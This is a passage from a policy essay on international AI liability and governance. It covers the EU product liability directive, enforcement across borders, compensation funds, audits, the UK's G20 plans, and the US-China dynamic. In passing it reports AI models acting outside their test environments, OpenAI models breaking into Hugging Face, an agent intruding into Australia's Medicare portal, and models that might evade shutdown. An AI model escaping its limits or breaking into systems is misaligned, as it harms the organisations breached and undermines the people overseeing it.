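The company might reply that a wrong dose is information and not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument from an Austrian newspaper, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new directive still excludes mere information. But under it, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer and should design the software not to behave dangerously, so the patient seems to have the better argument.

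Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records and usage logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
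- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Under the directive, she does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The defendants can rebut any presumption, for example with evidence that she mistyped the dose.

An American statute may also help her. It lets people involved in foreign lawsuits ask a US federal court to order a company in its district to hand over evidence. The court can refuse, but the request does not depend on a treaty.

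The directive makes the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component jointly liable, so she can claim the full €100,000 from either. The developer can avoid liability if the app's design caused the defect. The developer's contract with the Singapore company may determine which of them ultimately pays, but it cannot reduce what they owe her.

A court in Singapore will generally enforce a German judgment only if the defendant was present in Germany or accepted the German court's authority. An injury in Munich is not enough, so if the Singapore company ignores the case, the injured woman may be unable to enforce her judgment there. California has a statute for enforcing foreign money judgments, which makes a judgment against the California developer easier to enforce, but the developer could still argue that the German court had no proper authority over it.

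The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is meant to solve this problem, but it would not help her because, at the end of 2025, Singapore had not joined and the United States had signed but not ratified it. The convention has applied in the EU since September 2023 and in the UK since July 2025. Even between members, its ground for physical injury covers a judgment only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the court that issued it. The companies built the model in California and the app in Singapore, so the patient would probably need another ground, such as the defendants' consent. The convention also excludes privacy and defamation, and it lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages.

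The directive gets around this by letting the victim also sue the EU-based importer or authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. She can enforce a German judgment against either throughout the EU. This is less reliable for software, because a patient who downloads an app directly from Singapore may have no importer to sue. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the company must have a representative in the EU, but that could be a small consultancy with little money. The directive does not require any of these businesses to carry insurance.

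### The same injury in Nairobi

Now suppose the assistant makes the same mistake in a Kenyan hospital and the patient suffers the same injury.

| Step | Patient in Munich | Patient in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Court | German court | Kenyan court, which must allow her to serve papers on defendants abroad |
| Law | German law under Rome II | Usually Kenyan law; a court in Singapore would normally apply Kenyan and Singaporean law together |
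| Proof | Defect, with disclosure and presumptions | Usually negligence, with weaker help on technical evidence |
| Payment | Importer or representative in the EU, if there is one | Hospital in Kenya; foreign companies only if courts abroad cooperate |

The Kenyan patient can most easily sue the hospital, which had the least control over the model. Like the German patient, she can ask an American court for evidence. But a judgment from Nairobi faces the same obstacles to enforcement in Singapore as one from Munich, and no law gives her a substitute defendant to sue, as European law does with the importer.

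She could also sue the developer in the United States, but American judges can dismiss a case they think belongs abroad. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court approved the dismissal of a claim over an air crash in Scotland, although Scottish law was less favourable to the victims' families. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, an American court sent the victims' claims to India on condition that the company accept the Indian courts' authority. The company settled in 1989 for $470 million, to cover hundreds of thousands of claimants.

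This difference affects safety as well as fairness. Liability, like a national audit, protects people best where the law is already strong. Germans use decimal commas and can sue, so the developer has a much stronger financial reason to correct an error with decimal commas than one that appears only in Swahili.

### What European law leaves out

The EU directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, whose customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand is strictly liable in the EU if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses them money.

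The directive also does not compensate organisations, or cover harm from a model that nobody has put on the European market or into service there. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would fall outside it for both reasons. Free open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside a commercial activity, and the company that builds it into a product is liable instead. If the Singapore company had used a free open-weight model from a university, it alone might have had to pay the Munich patient.

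A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which could have included discrimination claims. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

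In October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for rules that also cover testing and development. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for victims, because fines under the AI Act do not go to them.

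Even the directive that survived does not yet apply evenly. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. A victim cannot normally sue a private company directly under an EU directive, so a patient in Vienna might have to rely on older Austrian law or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

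### The United States and Singapore

American victims mostly rely on state tort law. OpenAI alone had faced about a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harms by August 2026, according to Axios. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, so most victims will have to prove negligence. Judges also disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed.

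Ramakrishnan proposes a change that judges could make without new legislation. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or wrong if a human did it, such as urging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. This resembles the European presumption for obvious malfunctions, except that an American jury would not have to infer negligence.

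Others want strict liability. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying the existing American rules for ultrahazardous activities. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. A similar rule in Kenya would make it easier to start a case against the American developer, but not to collect damages.

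Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could discourage open-source development. Medicine provides some evidence for this kind of effect. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied American suppliers of plastics for medical implants, whose risk of being sued rose sharply around 1990. Innovation in the implants that depended on these plastics fell substantially. A model developer could likewise stop selling to small health companies, because one patient's injury might cost it more than the contract earns.

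Kahn also reports that in October 2026 the White House ordered frontier companies to disclose incidents with rogue agents immediately and to help the affected organisations repair the damage. This could bring relief faster than a lawsuit, but it depends on the administration's willingness to press the companies.

Singapore has no general statute that makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured patient there usually has to prove negligence or a breach of contract. The Singapore company therefore faces a stricter law when it injures a patient in Germany than when it injures one at home. Japan has had strict product liability since 1995, but only for physical goods, so the law does not cover a standalone app.

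### Common rules, insurance and funds

Governments could agree on minimum rules, such as allowing injured people to sue in their home country and see the relevant test records. Each country could then add further protections. The EU directive instead forbids member states to give victims more or less protection than it sets out.

A model law is easier to negotiate, since each country can adopt it in whole or in part. The UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, published one in 2024 on contracts that automated systems make, and it could draft another on injuries. But countries that adopt the same text can still refuse to enforce each other's judgments unless the text also covers enforcement.

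Compulsory insurance would help with collecting the money. Weil would require more cover as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, so a developer that could not get insurance would have to find the capital elsewhere or not deploy the model. Car insurance offers a precedent for handling claims across borders. Under the Green Card system, which links more than 40 mostly European countries, a person injured by a visiting driver can claim from a bureau in their own country, which then recovers the money from the foreign insurer. An AI bureau in Nairobi could likewise pay the patient and then seek repayment from the developer's insurer.

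Insurers may not want to cover AI harms, however. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes them pulling back from AI risks, and standard clauses that exclude generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, writes that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

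The most complete models are the treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents. They make one party liable, so victims do not have to work out who was at fault. That party must have insurance, and its liability usually has a limit. A fund or governments pay part of the damage above that limit. The oil treaties state their limits in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.40.

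| Scheme | Who pays first | First limit | Additional money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers, 1992 conventions | Shipowner | Up to 89.8 million SDR (about $125 million), depending on the ship's size | Fund paid for by oil importers raises the total to 203 million SDR, or 750 million in countries that joined a supplementary fund |
| Nuclear plants, revised Paris and Brussels conventions | Operator | At least €700 million | Governments raise the total to €1.5 billion |
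| Nuclear plants, US Price-Anderson Act | Operator's insurer | $500 million | Other reactor operators raise the total to about $16 billion |

The oil scheme has the best record. Its funds have dealt with about 150 spills since 1978 and settled most claims out of court. Victims sue in the country where the pollution did its damage, and other members must enforce the judgment, a protection the patient in Munich lacks. But the damage from large spills has exceeded the scheme's limits. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the scheme had about €172 million available, roughly 11 percent of the €1.6 billion or so in damage that Spanish courts later found. The United States never joined, partly because it considered the limits too low.

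The nuclear treaties have been used much less. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to other countries. Japan had not joined any before the Fukushima accident in 2011. The plant's operator was insured for ¥120 billion, but compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, which it could pay only with government support. The American scheme, a national law, paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, far below its limit.

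An AI treaty could channel liability to the developer, which is easy to identify and usually richer than its customers. This would help victims, but a hospital that ignored an AI assistant's warnings would have less reason to be careful unless the developer could recover some of the money from it. Weil rejects the American nuclear model for AI mainly because it limits liability. Weil argues that developers should bear the whole risk because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, whereas engineers know how to make a reactor safe.

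A levy on AI developers could fund compensation for ordinary injuries more easily than for catastrophes. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a 1 percent levy would raise $1 billion. That could pay 10,000 patients $100,000 each, wherever they lived, but it would cover only a thousandth of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Preventing harm on that scale matters far more than compensating for it, and audits are one of the few ways to check that a developer is trying to prevent it.

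### Audit reports in court

The patient in Munich could ask the court for any audit report on the model. If an auditor had warned about decimal commas before the release, her case would be much stronger. The report could also defeat the common defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so an outside evaluator's published finding would count even if the developer had never read it.

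A favourable report would help the companies less. Under the directive, obeying the law is a complete defence only if the legal requirement caused the defect. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 might show that the Singapore company was careful, but the patient does not have to prove carelessness. American law can protect companies more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the federal government's full approval of a medical device blocks most injury claims under state law.

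Some proposals would extend this kind of protection to AI. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from lawsuits as a "carrot" for developers that accept outside audits and disclose more. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Such immunity could stop a Kenyan patient from suing in California, where the developer keeps its money, though it would not bind a German court applying German law.

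Ramakrishnan would instead make a developer pay extra damages if it injured someone and had not hired competent, independent auditors. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable. This seems the better design, because it would still give developers a reason to hire an auditor without denying victims compensation whenever the auditor missed something. Developers would still be tempted to choose an auditor who puts little in writing.

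Auditors can also be liable, depending on the country. After the French breast implant fraud, women sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland in Germany and France. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that the company had been negligent. An AI auditor whose reports are accepted in ten countries could face a different rule in each about what it owes third parties.

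A non-profit evaluator like METR could not pay for even one serious accident, so unlimited liability might drive it out of the field. With no liability at all, it would face little financial penalty for a careless report. As a compromise, Germany limits what the financial auditor of a listed company can owe its client to €16 million for ordinary negligence, but sets no limit for gross negligence. AI regulators could set a similar limit and require insurance up to that amount.

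Evaluators' close ties to the leading developers could also matter in court. Ramakrishnan warns that a victim might struggle to find an expert willing to give evidence against a developer. German courts usually appoint their own experts, which helps, but for a frontier model they would have to choose from the same small group.

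## Can coordination work without the United States and China?

When a German court orders an AI developer to disclose its test records, the developer will usually be based in the United States or China. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15 percent, according to a UN panel's figures cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Neither government signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models or the Paris Declaration.

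Without the United States and China, other countries can still agree on one form for incident reports, accept each other's audits, test any model whose weights are public and decide what their hospitals may buy. But they have no inspectors inside laboratories in California or Beijing, and they cannot stop the American or Chinese government from keeping inspectors out. They are therefore better placed to deal with a medication assistant that gets doses wrong than with an unreleased model that escapes its developer's control.

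### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants both the United States and China included. Both belong to the G20, and Britain takes over its presidency after the leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain's expertise could make it an "honest broker", and pointed to its relationships with the EU, the US and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

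On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI systems do what people want, and people can tell when something is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks;
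- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham added that the experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Britain hopes for agreement when G20 leaders meet in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham conceded that some safeguards might have to start sooner. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a British AI law has no date and would come only after the international principles. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and Kenya could benefit from it well before anyone signs a compact.

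Britain had already endorsed almost everything in the guardrails three weeks earlier in Paris. The new element is the forum, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China can insist on removing any sentence. Under the American presidency, G20 ministers adopted a different sort of compact, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and factory floors.

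Commentators have raised other doubts. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), published in October, described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timeline could shift dramatically.

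The institute's own advice suggests that November 2027 is late. The institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. Frontier developers may release several generations of models before then.

The MP Liam Byrne asked Burnham whether the laboratories would accept his principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that even people in the laboratories were worried and thought intervention was needed. This reply is encouraging, but a company can want rules and still withhold an evaluator's evidence from the public.

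In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against loss of control over AI but needs the United States and China to take part. He is probably right about that danger, because it can arise inside a laboratory before any other country has a product to inspect. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of what Britain could do with countries of its own size, which increasingly see a need to cooperate.

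A more pessimistic paper from Chatham House (2026) suggests that rapid global agreement may become possible only after a crisis, as agreement on nuclear safety did after Chernobyl. If so, a draft with detailed standards could be valuable even if the G20 rejects it in 2027, because governments in a hurry tend to use whatever text is ready. But the crisis would do serious harm before any agreement, and the world might not recover from some AI disasters.

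### What China proposes

China's published position overlaps with the Call more than the country's absence suggests. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supported testing AI systems according to their level of risk and discussing an international governance institution within the UN. It also asked countries to respect each other's sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) again gave the UN a central role and called for risk testing and sharing information about threats.

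A Chinese official could therefore accept a sentence about independent checks and still refuse foreign inspectors, since China's own regulator already tests public chatbots.

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later, as Tanner and colleagues report. Asia Times (2026) counted partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the global South, probably not counting China. The organization's headquarters is tentatively planned for Shanghai. At the same conference, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and to remain under human control.

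Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is very different from an inspectorate. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as a counterweight to American influence over global norms, and criticises both China and the United States for talking more about who may have AI models than about what the models do. The organisation may still offer more than a safety declaration to countries that want computing power and training. In the consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

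A separate Chinese initiative is closer to auditing. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. If the 29 countries accepted tests from such a pool while the Paris signatories accepted only their own, developers would face two systems of recognised audits. Countries outside both groups could compare the results if each side published its methods.

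### What the two governments have discussed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on 19 May, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The United States was slower to announce one, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time.

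The two leaders went further in Washington in September, agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduling a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its announced agenda was risks and benefits. Neither side announced that it would accept the other's test results or let the other test its models.

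The United States and China do face some of the same dangers. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) advises low expectations for the summit, but lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests or training environments. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that rules in several places, including American states and China, increasingly call for tests for the gravest dangers and quick reports when something goes wrong. It suggests keeping some of these tests classified and letting scientists standardise others for international use.

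Such an exchange could start with methods, since a country can share how it measures whether a model evades shutdown without revealing how the model was built. But third countries would learn from an incident channel between the United States and China only what one of the two chose to pass on. Australia would not have learned of the breach of its Medicare portal through such a channel.

### What other countries can demand

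**Market access.** A government can bar developers from selling models that lack an accepted audit. The EU has the clearest power to do this, and Japan, India or the UK could pass laws to do the same. A developer that cares only about money will agree to an audit if it expects to earn more in that market than the audit costs.

Suppose an audit costs $2 million, including staff time, and a developer makes a yearly profit of $500,000 in each of ten small countries. A country that demands its own audit will probably lose the product. If all ten accept the same audit and refuse unaudited models, the developer has $5 million a year at stake and a reason to comply. Recognising each other's audits therefore gives small countries bargaining power as well as saving money.

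But if the developer fears that the audit will leak a training method worth $100 million to its rivals, the profit from ten small markets could not outweigh that risk, though the profit from the EU might. If the developer's own government forbids the access, as the American government could, auditors will not get it however profitable the markets are.

If Kenya refused the medication assistant, the developer might wait for nurses' complaints to change the government's mind. Kenya's threat to refuse is more believable if another audited product can do the job. The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

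Governments can coordinate through public procurement. A health ministry, for example, can require an audit report for any AI system it buys, usually without a new law, though private buyers can still choose unaudited systems. Public purchases account for about an eighth of the economy in OECD countries, so governments acting together are large customers. The main drawbacks are higher prices and fewer bidders.

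The American government already uses its purchases this way, though for a different purpose. According to Tanner and colleagues, a June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer facing an audit clause might offer governments a separate, audited version and everyone else the ordinary one. It might also sell only through companies like the Singaporean one in the medication example, which could not force the developer to open its files.

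**Control of inputs.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies supply much of their memory. In principle, the three governments could allow sales only to customers who accept audits. Their companies would lose a great deal of revenue, and the governments would anger the United States, which they depend on for defence. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government influence over their export.

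These suppliers are moving politically towards the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI and chip supply chains, in June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles. Developers also own enough chips to keep working for some time, so a cutoff would mostly delay future models and would not give outsiders immediate access to test records.

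OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration although the United States did not. Getting companies to sign requires almost nothing of other governments, and signing suits the companies up to a point. However, in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set AI standards, as PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports.

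Companies that signed earlier commitments have followed through unevenly. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the Chinese developer Zhipu and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but Zhipu was not among the 12 companies whose published frameworks METR reviewed in December 2025. Governments can make such promises more binding by writing them into purchasing contracts or by treating false safety claims as misleading advertising, but the easiest response for developers is to promise less next time.

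### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

Financial auditing offers a real-world test of whether market access works as leverage. China cited sovereignty and state secrets in refusing, for more than a decade, to give the PCAOB, the American board that inspects auditors, full access to the files of Chinese firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales.

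Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021, the PCAOB found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put more than 200 companies at risk of a trading ban.

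China began to give way in April 2022, when its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials had to lead inspections in China. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August. Under it, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its inspectors could see complete, unredacted working papers and interview the auditors' staff.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining work by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its finding. Later that month Congress shortened the three years to two, so China would have less time if it denied access again.

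The first inspection reports, in May 2023, showed why access mattered. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits they reviewed and in three of the four PwC audits. In each case, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. These deficiencies did not prove that the companies' accounts were false, and the PCAOB said first inspections in other countries had found similar problems. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, partly because more than a thousand PwC staff had shared answers to training tests.

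At the end of 2025 the agreement was still in place, the PCAOB had made no new finding against China, and no company had lost its listing under the act. The threat alone worked, and it was credible because the law set a deadline that officials could not easily waive and because Congress had asked for something specific. A coalition could easily copy both features by passing laws that set the same deadline and state exactly which records an AI auditor must see.

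### Where the comparison fails

Other advantages are harder to reproduce. The United States controlled the world's largest stock market, and many Chinese companies had no equally good place to raise money, although Hong Kong was a partial substitute. A coalition of middle powers would be making demands of the two countries with the most computing power. Its members would also have to stay united when Washington or Beijing offered one of them a better deal.

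PCAOB inspectors had detailed auditing standards and knew what a complete file looked like, while AI evaluators can disagree by 20 points on the same model. Even if AI evaluation had settled standards, a delay like the 20 months between the act and the agreement would be long for AI.

Open-weight models are a more basic problem, because a country that refuses one cannot recall the copies. Chatham House described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as competitive with the latest American models when the company promised to release its weights in July 2026. Chatham House also warned that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would fall hardest on firms that cannot afford American prices, and cited an estimate that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

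Yet open weights also let testers in London, Singapore and Nairobi download the same model, remove its safeguards and publish what they find without Beijing's permission. They still cannot see the training data or what the developer knew. A government can then set conditions for the businesses it can regulate, such as the hospital that uses the model or the cloud company that runs it. These conditions would do little to stop a criminal with a private copy.

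Models that developers use internally are also beyond the reach of foreign governments, because there is no sale to block. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal were both in internal use, and OpenAI was not asking to sell either system.

Governments could attach the condition to the company instead. A developer that wanted to sell any product in the coalition's markets would have to let auditors examine how it uses its unreleased models at home. The American act worked a little like this, since a company that wanted American investors had to use an auditor whose files in China were open to inspection.

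But two weeks before the 2022 agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw their shares from New York. They cited the cost and the small volume of trading there, though many observers suspected that China did not want Americans reading their auditors' files. An AI developer could similarly keep its best model at home if the model is worth more for building the next one than for sale abroad. Its foreign customers may never know the model exists.
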